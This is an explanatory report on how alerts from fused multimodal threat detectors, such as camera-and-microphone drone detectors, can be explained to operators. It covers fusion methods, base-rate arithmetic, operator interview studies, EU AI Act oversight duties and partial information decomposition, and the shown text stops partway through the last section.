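# Explaining multimodal threat alerts to the people who must act on them

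## What a fused alert is and what its receiver must decide

Multimodal threat detection is the automatic search for dangers such as drones, weapons or network intrusions in several kinds of data at once. Each kind of data, such as video, audio, radar, text or network logs, is called a *modality*. A *fused model* combines two or more modalities into one prediction, usually a score between 0 and 1. When the score passes a threshold, the system issues an *alert*, a message that a possible threat needs a human decision. The *operator* is the person who must act on the alert or dismiss it, such as an emergency manager, security analyst, baggage screener or dispatcher.

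Researchers in explainable AI develop methods to show people why a model produced a given output. A fused alert raises questions that a single-sensor alert does not: which modalities the score rests on, whether each would have supported the score by itself, and how much weight their agreement deserves. Operators have little time to answer these questions during *triage*, the first quick decision to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert.

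### One alert, from the fence to the guard's screen

Suppose a fuel depot has a camera and a microphone on its north fence. Shortly after two in the morning, the microphone picks up a steady whine while the camera records a dark speck above the tree line. Software cuts both streams into short time windows, turns the sound into a spectrogram (a picture of how much energy the sound carries at each frequency), and passes it to a fused model along with the video frames. The model's output for "drone" is 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.80, so the night guard's screen shows "drone, north fence, 0.91". The guard can dismiss the alert, turn a second camera towards the trees, or escalate, which at this depot means stopping the tanker loading and calling the police.

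*WAVE-DETR Multi-Modal Visible and Acoustic Real-Life Drone Detector* (2025) describes a drone detector that uses a camera and a microphone. The system in *TRIDENT* (Alla, Yahia and Loscri, 2025) also uses a receiver for the radio link between a drone and its pilot. It works on quarter-second segments, each containing audio, seven video frames and one radio spectrogram, aligned by shared timestamps. *MMAUD* (2024), a dataset for training such systems, combines data from stereo cameras, laser rangefinders, radar and microphone arrays.

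Designers combine sensors because each type fails under different conditions. Microphones have a shorter range than radar and suffer from wind and background noise, according to *EchoHawk* (2026), while radar struggles with the weak echo of a small drone and with clutter near the ground. Cameras are less reliable in poor light or when obstacles block their view. Radio receivers must separate a drone's signal from Wi-Fi and Bluetooth traffic in the same band. A guard who sees only the 0.91 can't tell whether it came mostly from a microphone on a windy night, which would be a reason to check before calling anyone.

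The word "drone" on the screen also needs explaining. Engineers at the Dutch research organisation TNO divide the task into detection (something is there), tracking (it moves along this path) and identification (it is a drone, perhaps of this type). A system can do well at one and badly at another. Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues (2024) write in *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* that evidence does not currently support the performance claims made for commercial systems, and that no standard test exists. They propose testing systems in scenarios drawn up with end users, who also decide how much each measure of performance should count. Without such a test, the guard cannot look up how often an alert scored 0.91 at a depot fence turns out to be a drone.

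### Where the modalities join

How much of the missing information a system could supply depends on the point at which it joins its modalities.

In *late fusion*, each modality has its own complete model, and only the models' outputs are combined. In *CNN-Based UAV Detection and Classification Using Sensor Fusion*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2023) trained one neural network on camera images, another on radar maps of distance and speed, and a third on audio spectrograms. A logistic regression then combined the resulting probabilities by multiplying each by a learned weight, adding them up and converting the sum back into a probability. On a mixture of field recordings and open datasets, they report detection F-scores (a joint measure of misses and false alarms) up to 15.6% better than with individual sensors. A screen in such a system could show the guard the weights and the separate results,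 such as 0.40 for the camera and 0.97 for the microphone. It could not show whether the whine came from the direction of the speck, because the combining step receives only probabilities.

Some systems combine detections instead of probabilities. Wimalajeewa Wewelwala, Tedesso and Davis (2024), in *Multi-Stage Fusion Architecture for Small-Drone Localization and Identification*, matched moving dots in camera images with positions computed from the drones' radio signals. At several hundred metres a small drone fills only a few pixels, too few to tell one model from another, so the system identifies it from peculiarities of its radio transmitter. An operator could learn exactly what each sensor contributed, and would also learn that when a drone flies without transmitting, the camera can still detect it but the system can't identify it.

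*Intermediate fusion* gives each modality its own network but joins the networks' internal features before any final verdict. Sakellariou, Votis and colleagues (2026) did this with a thermal camera, an ordinary camera and radar in *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps*. Each camera's network summarises a detected object as a 7 by 7 grid, with several hundred numbers or more in each cell. A given cell covers roughly the same part of the object in both grids, so the researchers stacked the grids and used another network to detect patterns across them, such as a hot region that coincides with a compact shape in the visible image. They added the radar features, which have no image geometry, afterwards. Combining features this way helps detection but makes the score harder to explain. If the score rises because heat and shape coincide, that part of the score cannot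 be attributed to either camera alone. This is an *interaction*, the part of a prediction that arises only from modalities taken together.

Alla and colleagues also tried intermediate fusion, using a gated unit, a small learned component that sets how much of each modality's features passes through for a given input. Gate values show how much of a signal passed one point in the network, but not what later layers did with it. They are therefore an incomplete explanation, although they are easy to display and can look like a ready-made one.

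Labels such as "late fusion" are unreliable. Sakellariou and colleagues call their method late fusion because it combines features from high up in each network, while most of the systems they compare it with combine final decisions. A buyer who wants to know what a product can show its operators should ask exactly what the product combines.

*Early fusion* combines data from different sensors before any model makes a prediction from them. Larrat (2025), in *A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition*, converted audio, visible video, infrared video and radar into arrays of the same shape, 1,000 time steps by 128 features, and merged them into a single block of data for one model. Larrat describes the merged block as a structure that "abstracts away the origin of each feature vector", so the system has no separate prediction for each sensor to display.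 A designer using early fusion can instead keep each sensor's data in its own columns. An analyst can then trace influence back to those columns, but the system still makes no separate predictions.

Larrat's reported accuracy of 98.1% deserves caution. The block contains 800 samples, 200 from each of the four modalities, so each sample appears to hold data from only one sensor. The radar recordings also come from a different dataset than the rest, so the model seems to have learned to classify a clip from any one of four sensors rather than to weigh data from four sensors pointed at the same object in the sky. Larrat also duplicated recordings to even out the numbers before splitting them into training and test sets, so copies of the same recording could be in both.

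### Why agreement between sensors can mean much or little

In a simpler version of the depot example, sensors A and B each give a yes or a no for every time window, and a real threat occurs in 1 window out of 100,000. Sensor A catches 95% of threats and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 windows without a threat. Over 10 million windows, A catches 95 of the 100 threats and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of its alerts that are real threats, is therefore 95 out of 10,095, or about 0.9%.

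The system could instead alert only when sensor B also detects a threat. B catches 90% of threats, but its false-alarm rate is 1%, ten times A's. If the two sensors err independently, B confirms on average 100 of A's 10,000 false alarms (1%) and 85.5 of A's 95 hits (90%). The share of alerts that are real rises to 85.5 out of 185.5, about 46%.

Suppose instead that the same things often cause false alarms in both A and B. Wind can shake a branch in front of the camera and roar in the microphone, and a low helicopter can look and sound like a drone. If half of A's false alarms also trigger B, 5,000 of them remain, and about 1.7% of the fused alerts are real.

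| Share of A's false alarms that also trigger B | False alerts in 10 million windows | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 46% |
| 2% | 200 | 30% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |

The same calculation in odds shows where the difference arises:

$$\text{odds of a threat after both alarms} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{h_A}{f_A} \times \frac{h_B}{f_{B|A}}$$

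Here *h* is a hit rate, *f* is a false-alarm rate, and *f* with the subscript B|A is the share of A's false alarms that also trigger B. Sensor A multiplies the odds by 950. Sensor B multiplies them by 90 if its false alarms are independent of A's, but by only 1.8 if half of A's false alarms also trigger it.

B's data sheet is the same in both cases, because a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million windows whether 100 or 5,000 of them coincide with A's. Tests of each sensor on its own therefore cannot distinguish an alert worth a call to the police from one that is almost certainly false. That requires recordings of both sensors at the same place and time, which are scarce. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) names their absence as the one obstacle to the next stage of its project. The project needs them to measure whether fusion improves detection and to set alert thresholds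 according to the consequences of false alarms and misses.

The calculation treats error rates as constant, although a windy week would change them, and counts each window separately, although a passing lorry may set off ten in a row. It also assumes that A and B catch threats independently of each other, but this hardly affects the result, since even the greatest possible overlap in their hits would only raise 46% to 47%. The base rate matters much more. If threats occur in 1 window out of 10,000, the two shares become about 90% and 15%, so a guard who has heard of drones at a neighbouring depot should read the same alert differently. Requiring A and B to agree also increases the number of missed threats, from 5 in 100 with A alone to between 14 and 15.

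A learned fused model combines evidence by degrees rather than requiring two positive detections, but it faces the same problem. The detector that Sakellariou and colleagues built caught 422 of 435 drones in its test and wrongly flagged 92 of 1,521 other objects, so 82% of the objects it flagged were drones. Drones made up 22% of that test set. If they made up 1 in 1,000 of the objects that reach the classifier, the same error rates would reduce the share of correct flags to about 1.6%. The share could be lower still in the field, because the researchers aligned the sensors by pairing each camera sample with the nearest radar sample that had the same true label, and a live system has no true labels to match by.

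Real sensors are not always independent. Alla and colleagues point out that a camera and a microphone can fail together in cities, because buildings often block the camera's view in the same places where traffic drowns out the microphone. When they degraded all three modalities at once in testing, accuracy fell from 96.89% to 83.26%. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) judge that the assumption of independence is approximately right for image, sound and radio, which measure different physical phenomena, but weaker for visible and infrared cameras.

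Golovchits and colleagues also tested the Dempster–Shafer rule, a fusion method that attaches an uncertainty figure to every sensor. Each sensor divides a total of 1 between support for "drone", support for "no drone" and a remainder for lack of evidence, which is the uncertainty figure. If a camera and a microphone both put 0.8 on "drone" and leave 0.2 as the remainder, the rule returns 0.96 for "drone" and a remainder of 0.04. That gain in certainty is justified if the sensors err independently, but two copies of a single camera would yield the same 0.96. If instead one sensor puts 0.8 on "drone" and the other puts 0.8 on "no drone", the rule gives each side 0.44 and leaves a remainder of 0.11. This is less than the 0.2 that either sensor started with, because the rule multiplies the two remainders. An operator who watched only the uncertainty figure would see it fall when the sensors strongly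 disagreed. In their experiments, the rule did no better than a simple average of the sensors' probabilities.

### What counts as an explanation

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews studies of explainability in multimodal models published between 2020 and early 2024. It adopts a definition under which an explanation must both stand in for the decision-maker (here the model) and be understandable to the people who use it. An explanation can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

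Most explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that software computes them from outside the model after training. At the depot, an engineer could silence the audio, run the model again and find that the score drops from 0.91 to 0.35. The drop of 0.56 is the audio's *attribution*, a measure of how much that input contributed. A model can instead be *interpretable by design*, built so that its prediction passes through evidence a person can inspect. Late fusion with a few visible weights is a modest example, although the networks that feed those weights remain opaque.

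An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what drove the model's output and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. Suppose the guard's screen draws a red box around the speck above the trees. The box is a *rationale*, a piece of the input offered as evidence, and the guard finds it convincing because a drone would be there. If the score would have stayed at 0.90 with the camera covered, the box is plausible but unfaithful. A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. For example, it might point to a constant hum from the depot's own electrical transformer, which looks absurd as evidence of a drone but is what the guard needs to dismiss the alert. The guard can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but to judge faithfulness somebody has to change the inputs, or look inside the model, and check what happens to the output.

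Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model's prediction does not show how often such alerts are real. "Half from the camera, half from the microphone" may describe the model exactly, but the description would be the same whether 46% or 1.7% of such alerts were real. The difference comes from how the sensors behave over thousands of quiet nights at that fence, which analyzing one prediction cannot reveal. An operator needs both the explanation and the rate of real alerts. A display that gives only the explanation may make the agreement of two sensors look like stronger evidence than it is.

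Kibria and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on models that use images and text or text alone, and that their evaluations of explanations are not very systematic or consistent. This is partly because researchers can mean several different outcomes when they ask whether an explanation helps.

### Trust, reliance and correct decisions

Stated trust is how much operators say they trust a system, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is how they use it. For alerts, the usual measure of reliance is *compliance*, how often operators act as the alert suggests. Frequent false alarms tend to lower compliance. Compliance does not measure whether operators' decisions are correct, because they can comply with a false alert as readily as with a real one.

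Suppose the depot's system with independent sensors produces 100 alerts, 46 of them real. Without any explanation, the guards escalate 40 of the real alerts and 20 of the false ones, so they make 74 correct decisions. The vendor then adds an attractive display that marks the suspected drone in red. Trust ratings go up, and the guards now escalate 45 of the real alerts and 45 of the false ones. Compliance has risen from 60 alerts to 90, but correct decisions have fallen to 54. A study that measured only trust or compliance would have reported a success.

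The guards now catch five more drones but make 25 more pointless calls to the police, so whether the depot is worse off depends on how much harm a missed drone does compared with a pointless call. A count of correct decisions can also mislead in the other direction. Where only 1.7% of alerts are real, a guard who dismisses every one is right more than 98% of the time but stops no threats. Researchers usually aim for *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires separate counts for real and false alerts.

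Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this chain. Interviews and surveys can establish what operators want to know and what they believe would help them, but a guard's request for red boxes doesn't show that red boxes improve triage. Mathematics can settle whether a score can be divided among its modalities at all, whatever the hardware. Tests on trained models can measure faithfulness without involving operators. Building a system that shows its evidence proves that such a display is feasible, and may also show how much accuracy is lost. Measuring the effect on decisions requires experiments in which people judge alerts with and without an explanation. The weakness of these experiments is usually the participants, who are often students or online workers with nothing at stake. Records from deployed systems, such as those of false alerts from a gun detector in Baltimore County's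 schools, involve real operators and real consequences but seldom include a comparison group. They can therefore show that decisions went wrong more easily than whether a better explanation would have corrected them.

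## What operators say they need, and what the law requires

Much of the interview research on alert explanations comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer networks for intrusions. Their alerts are based on network and system logs rather than cameras and microphones, but their analysts face much the same choice as the depot guard, and far more often. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, 62% of which analysts ignore. Spending one minute on each alert would take eight analysts a full eight-hour shift.

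Neither Rastogi and colleagues nor the researchers who questioned ships' officers and emergency managers showed anyone a fused detector, so this report partly infers what operators would want in a fused alert from what they find missing from the alerts they already get.

### What security analysts ask for

Over three months, Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 analysts and interviewed 24. They recruited through professional forums and asked participants to pass the invitation on, which reaches specialists but favours the well connected. Of the interviewees, 9 did first-line triage, 11 investigated escalated alerts, and 4 were senior analysts who search for intrusions that triggered no alert. The survey showed screenshots of dashboards with attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines, and asked which of these features respondents found most actionable or trustworthy. The interviewers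 asked how analysts check an alert, what information they lack, and which kinds of explanation would make them more confident. They also showed some interviewees explanations of realistic alerts written by a language model.

During triage, the interviewees wanted a short summary, the known traces of an attack (such as an address on a blacklist) and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions or fields showing the model's uncertainty. A score alone did not satisfy them. One manager said a percentage would mean more "if I have some context about how that percentage was generated", such as the logs or past incidents it was based on.

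The paper's example shows how needs differ by role. Someone fails twice to log in to a company network from an outside address and succeeds on the third try. Within two minutes, 60 megabytes pass from that address to an internal machine. A first-line analyst needs to know that the address is external and that the pattern suggests a stolen password, which is enough to escalate the alert. The investigator who receives it needs a timeline and a list of other machines that may be affected. A senior analyst wants to see the model's internal workings, partly to improve the detection rules, though this finding is tentative because only four senior analysts were interviewed. Each log entry is harmless by itself, because people mistype passwords and move files every day. The sequence is suspicious, and a ranked list of separate features conveys a sequence poorly.

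Rastogi and colleagues also report that analysts would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This finding rests on what analysts said, as nobody observed them using a less accurate system. In the clearest supporting remark, one analyst estimated that extra information with an accuracy of 60% would still save time almost 60% of the time. That estimate leaves out the time lost in the other 40% of cases. If a misleading explanation wastes more than one and a half times the minutes that a good one saves, the analyst loses time overall, and a missed intrusion does much more harm than lost minutes. If the finding holds in practice, it's a warning to buyers, because a relevant-looking explanation can lead analysts to accept a worse detector.

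The paper's best-known idea may be its curve relating trust to detail, in which trust rises as explanations become more complex, then falls as they overload the reader. The researchers drew the curve by coding interview remarks for the complexity of the explanation and the trust expressed. The 20 published ratings, each out of 10, average about 4.8 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, so they show no fall. Half of the remarks coded as high complexity praise clear immediate actions, which are hardly complex. The fall may still be real, since interviewees complained about overload and the paper prints only part of the data, but the published ratings can't show where it begins.

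Rastogi and colleagues also report that analysts in a simulated centre took 3.3 minutes per alert with the researchers' role-based display and 4.1 minutes with a basic one. They don't report how many analysts took part or how they ran the comparison. They also don't report how many alerts the analysts judged correctly, and the faster triage time is of little use without that number.

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, ran a smaller study but used a real model. They interviewed ten people from one security operations centre and showed them two alerts for the same kind of attack, a scan in which an intruder probes a machine for openings. One alert came from a signature, a hand-written rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 packets of a certain type in a second. The other came from a neural network trained on a single modality, network traffic. The interviewees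 saw the neural network's alert without an explanation, with one from LIME, and with one from SHAP.

LIME and SHAP are widely used post hoc methods that rank features by their influence on a prediction. LIME runs the model many times on slightly altered copies of the input and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP replaces many combinations of features with values from other data and averages how much each feature changes the score. In Eriksson and Grov's illustration, the score is 0.7 or slightly less when other features are replaced, but only 0.1 when a random value replaces the sender's address, so the address receives a high attribution.

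For the real alert, the top three features under SHAP were a setting in the packet header (0.18), the packet's remaining lifetime (0.14) and a window size of zero (0.09). An analyst would need some skill to infer from these that someone was scanning the machine. The table also gave a total importance of 8.2. If that total covers all the features, the three listed made up only 5% of it, and the short list made the evidence look more concentrated than it was.

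One interviewee said that the methods pointed to features "I never would have thought of checking" and sped up the work. As a group, however, the interviewees saw no time advantage in either type of alert, and they thought the neural network's alerts took more knowledge to interpret. Many also wanted to understand the model itself, which surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had assumed that only developers needed to.

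The most useful answers came from a warm-up question about what makes a good alert. The interviewees wanted an alert's title to name the attack it is meant to detect. They wanted to know where the sensor sits, since a sensor behind a firewall sees different traffic from one in front of it, and how colleagues had handled earlier alerts of the same type. They also wanted the historical precision (positive predictive value) of the signature or model, which neither LIME nor SHAP can supply.

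### When the explanation becomes the workload

Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, argue that AI tools replace some of the work of reading alerts with the work of reading explanations, which they call *explanation load*. Their abstract reports 12 interviews with threat analysts, detection engineers and chief information security officers. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports 32, but it carries a note that AI wrote it and staff edited it. The abstract's figure is safer to use, although Singh may have carried out more interviews later.

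For example, suppose a tool reduces 300 alerts, which took 20 seconds each to read, to 40 cases that each include confidence scores, highlighted evidence and a record of where the data came from. If each case takes four minutes to read and check, the number of items falls by 87%, but the reading time rises from 100 minutes to 160. The extra time may still be worthwhile if it leads to better decisions. Singh and Mulgund didn't measure decisions in their interviews, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

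Their interviewees also said that trust rose after visible successes and fell after errors. When analysts disagreed with the tool, their organisations used routines such as a second opinion, dual approval or a written reason for the override. People asked both whether a decision was correct and whether they could defend it to auditors, lawyers or regulators.

Those two concerns can conflict. A depot guard who calls the police over a false alert can point to the 0.91 on the screen, but a guard who wrongly dismisses an alert with the same score has to explain why a human overruled the machine. If the depot requires written reasons only for dismissals, escalation becomes the safer choice for the guard, whatever the evidence from the fence. Requiring a short reason in both cases would at least remove that bias.

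### Ships' officers and emergency managers

Evidence from outside computer security is less closely related to threat detection. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students about a collision-avoidance assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at still images from an electronic chart and a ship-tracking display and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with the assistant's decision and importance scores for speed and rudder. The assistant was simulated with prepared images, and its decision was always correct.

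Trust was moderate and hardly differed between a simple encounter and dense traffic. Participants tended to disagree that they had changed their intentions after seeing the assistant. Most had already chosen the expected action and the assistant agreed with them, so they had little reason to change. Their answers therefore don't show that professionals ignore explanations. The survey also can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because nobody saw the assistant's decision without the importance scores.

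The written comments are more informative. Respondents thought the assistant could save time and give young officers confidence, but they worried that failed sensors, or jammed or falsified satellite positions, could produce a wrong recommendation. Some feared that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic themselves. Others mentioned distraction and the number of alarms already sounding on a ship's bridge. An importance score for the rudder does not address the worry about sensors, because an officer who suspects a falsified position needs to know whether it matches the radar.

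Emergency managers have a similar problem with what the public posts on social media. Kaufhold's *Exploring the evolving landscape of human-centred crisis informatics* reviews research in which they name information overload and doubtful trustworthiness among their main difficulties. Kaufhold adds that different roles need different information. An incident manager may want to know which street is flooded, while a press officer wants to know whether a rumour is solid enough to address in public. He expects future tools to combine text, images, audio and video and to explain their outputs to experts, but he bases this forecast on his experience in the field and does not test whether such explanations would help.

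dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2023), in *Towards XAI for Information Extraction on Online Media Data*, discuss the concerns of 35 disaster experts and practitioners whom Moitra and colleagues brought together in 2022. The practitioners wanted models' predictions to come with a justification. They already saw weak accountability in disaster management and feared that AI would make it worse. They also pointed out that training data often comes from wealthier countries and cities. This affects what a quiet map means, since a district without alerts may be undamaged, or it may have no power and few people posting.

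dela Cruz and colleagues also describe a system that recognised the type of crisis from tweets accurately but did much worse at finding details such as damaged infrastructure. If an alert reads "flood, bridge down, 0.90", the manager needs to know that the evidence for "flood" may be far better than the evidence for "bridge down". Managers' views on sensor feeds are harder to find. Of 27 AI-based disaster tools in a review that dela Cruz and colleagues cite, nine used social media, and only a small portion of tools used sensor readings, satellite images or mobile phone data.

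### Seven questions behind an alert

These answers, applied to the depot, suggest seven questions that an operator may need to settle. The replies in the table are invented.

| Question | Where it comes from | A useful reply at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Analysts who wanted the past precision of each alert type | Of the last 50 alerts like this one, 4 were drones |
| Which source points to a threat? | Analysts who wanted to know the sensor and its position | Mostly the microphone: without audio the score falls to 0.35 |
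| Do the sources conflict? | Officers' worries about faulty or falsified input | Yes: microphone 0.97, camera 0.40 |
| How sure is the system? | A manager who wanted to know how a percentage arose | 0.91, but less reliable in tonight's wind |
| What is missing? | Analysts who asked what a sensor can see, and disaster managers' concerns about unrepresentative data | The second camera has been offline since 01:40 |
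| What should be done? | Analysts who wanted a next step during triage | Point the gate camera at the trees and prepare to stop loading |
| Can the decision be justified later? | Disaster managers, senior analysts and chief security officers | Saved recordings, the model's version, the time and the guard's reason |

The question about conflict has the weakest direct support, because none of these researchers showed people two sensors that disagreed. But it matters most for fused alerts, since a single score can hide such a disagreement.

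Time pressure changes the order in which people need the replies. A drone flying at 15 metres a second that first appears 600 metres away reaches the fence in 40 seconds. The guard has time for a recommended action, one reason for it and one reason for doubt, such as "microphone only, strong wind". Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees also wanted actions first. This is risky because, as the same researchers acknowledge, a first-line analyst may have blind faith in an authoritative-looking explanation. Recommending a check with another sensor is safer in that respect than recommending evacuation, provided the check takes only a few seconds.

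Ten minutes later, a supervisor has to decide whether the depot should stay shut. By then the missing camera and the conflict between the sensors matter more than the first recommendation, and there is time to play back the sound. An investigator who arrives a week later starts with the question of justification and works backwards. Rastogi and colleagues recommend that every explanation carry a record of which model produced it, when, with what settings and from what training data. Although people read this record last, the system has to save it when the alert is raised. If engineers update the model the next morning without keeping the old version, they may be unable to reproduce the explanation the guard saw.

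Time pressure does not always depend on role. A senior analyst on call during an active attack has as little time as a first-line analyst, and a first-line analyst writing a handover report may want all the detail. A display that hides information according to job title will show the senior analyst too much and the first-line analyst too little. It would be better to show everyone the short version first and let them open the rest, except where access rules forbid it.

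### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from one

Operators' requests for explanations don't show that explanations would help them. In interviews, operators judge an example alert with no other alerts waiting, and the explanation they see is usually correct. They cannot easily predict how they would use an explanation at the end of a night shift, or whether they would notice if it were wrong. They may also ask for more information because it makes a decision feel safer, even when it doesn't change the decision.

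There are already signs that what operators say they want may not improve results. *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 139 people in which explanations failed to improve performance, and users with cybersecurity knowledge trusted the system less after seeing them. In a pilot at one security centre, analysts made little use of the explanation tools. Operators' answers are still useful, because interviews are good for finding facts that a display leaves out, such as a sensor's position or the history of an alert type. An experiment that tests only LIME against no explanation would never show that analysts wanted something else.

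### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these wishes into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. At the depot, the vendor is the provider and the company that runs the site is the deployer. The Act uses "operator" to mean providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain, rather than the person at the screen.

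Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used, its limitations, and circumstances that could lead to risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. Article 13 therefore doesn't require a separate explanation with every alert. A vendor could state the detector's overall accuracy in tests, and a guard would still not know how often alerts at a particular fence are real.

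Article 14, on human oversight, deals more directly with the person at the screen. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The 2024 text adds that they must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For the depot, this suggests training, a way to dismiss an alert, and some information about when the microphone is unreliable. The article doesn't settle whether the screen must show separate scores for the microphone and the camera.

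In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and they see difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of it. A vendor can put a warning about over-reliance in the manual, but the depot decides whether one guard watches four screens and how it treats a guard who dismissed a real alert. It is also much easier for an inspector to check that the manual contains the warning than to check whether a guard remembers it during a night shift.

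Whether these articles apply depends on what the system is for. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. For other uses, the main place to check is Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk areas. The table applies that list, as adopted in 2024, to some common kinds of threat detection.

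| Use | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls or setting priorities for police, fire or ambulance dispatch | High-risk |
| Identifying people at a distance from their faces or other physical features | High-risk where the law permits it at all |
| Detecting people in the context of border control | High-risk |
| Detecting drones at a power station | High-risk if the detector is a safety component in the supply of electricity |
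| Detecting guns on camera without identifying people | Not on the list by name, but high-risk if the system also sets dispatch priorities |
| Detecting network intrusions in a company | Usually not high-risk: the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure |
| Screening baggage at airports | Mainly a matter for the EU's separate rules on aviation security |

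Small differences in how a component is used can change whether it fulfils a safety function. The 2026 amendment clarifies that it does if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A drone detector that automatically shuts down equipment at a power station fits this description better than one that only records flights for a monthly report. The fuel depot is less certain because the list names the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not petrol or diesel.

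For airport scanners, the Act leaves many details to existing product laws. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to products under one group of these laws, which includes aviation security. But the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the technical rules for such equipment, so baggage screeners may eventually benefit from them indirectly.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems in the Annex III areas, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to high-risk AI embedded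 in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

A buyer who wants an alert to show each sensor's evidence, or the share of past alerts at the site that were real, should put this in the purchase contract. Articles 13 and 14 don't specifically require a vendor to provide either, even after those dates.

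## Why a fused prediction cannot always be divided among its inputs

For some detectors, the evidence lies in the combination of camera and microphone data, so no vendor can usefully show how much of a score came from each, even if a purchase contract requires it. The obstacle is mathematical, so better sensors and faster computers do not remove it.

### A threat that neither input contains

Suppose an office door has a badge reader and a face camera, and the system raises an alert when the badge and the face belong to different people. Two employees, Ann and Ben, use the door equally often, and in a test, half of the entries are mismatches. If an analyst knows only that the badge is Ben's, the chance of a mismatch is still 50%. It is also 50% if the analyst knows only that the face is Ann's. An analyst who knows both facts knows that the entry is a mismatch.

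Information theory can measure this. One *bit* is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, or about whether an entry in this test is a mismatch, since half of the entries are. The *mutual information* between an input and a threat is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the threat that the input removes. Here the badge alone removes 0 bits, the face alone removes 0 bits, and the two together remove 1 bit. If only 1 entry in 1,000 were a mismatch, each input alone would still remove 0 bits, and the two together would remove about 0.011 bits because there would be little uncertainty to remove.

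Suppose the vendor explains an alert with a heat map over the face and a highlight on the badge number. The same heat map and highlight could appear when Ben uses his own badge, so they don't explain why the alert was raised. "Ben's badge, Ann's face" does explain it, but this describes a relation between the inputs, not a property of either one. The vendor could assign half a bit to each input, and the shares would add up correctly. But a guard might conclude from them that half the evidence remains when the camera fails, when in fact none does.

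### Four parts and three equations

Most pairs of sensors overlap to some extent, and *partial information decomposition* is an attempt to keep account of the overlap. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed it, and Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, applied it to multimodal datasets and models. It splits the information that two modalities carry about a target into four parts. For a camera *C*, a microphone *M* and a threat *Y*, these are the *redundancy* *R*, which either sensor supplies, the *unique* parts *U* with the subscripts C and M, which only that sensor supplies, and the *synergy* *S*, which only the pair supplies. Three equations link them to mutual information, written *I*:

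$$I(C;Y) = R + U_C$$

$$I(M;Y) = R + U_M$$

$$I(C,M;Y) = R + U_C + U_M + S$$

Engineers can estimate the left-hand sides from recordings with known outcomes, although raw video and sound require approximations. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, but there are only three equations. If 0.1 bits are added to both the redundancy and the synergy in any solution, and 0.1 bits are subtracted from each unique part, all three equations still hold. Measuring what the camera adds for someone who already knows the microphone's reading doesn't help, because the result is the camera's unique part plus the synergy, which is the third equation minus the second.

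The equations do fix the difference between redundancy and synergy:

$$R - S = I(C;Y) + I(M;Y) - I(C,M;Y)$$

Earlier researchers used this difference (or its negative) by itself and called it *interaction information*. It can be negative, which makes no sense for an amount of information. Williams and Beer explain that this happens because it confounds redundancy with synergy. A value of zero is also ambiguous, because the sensors may provide no redundant or synergistic information, or one bit of each.

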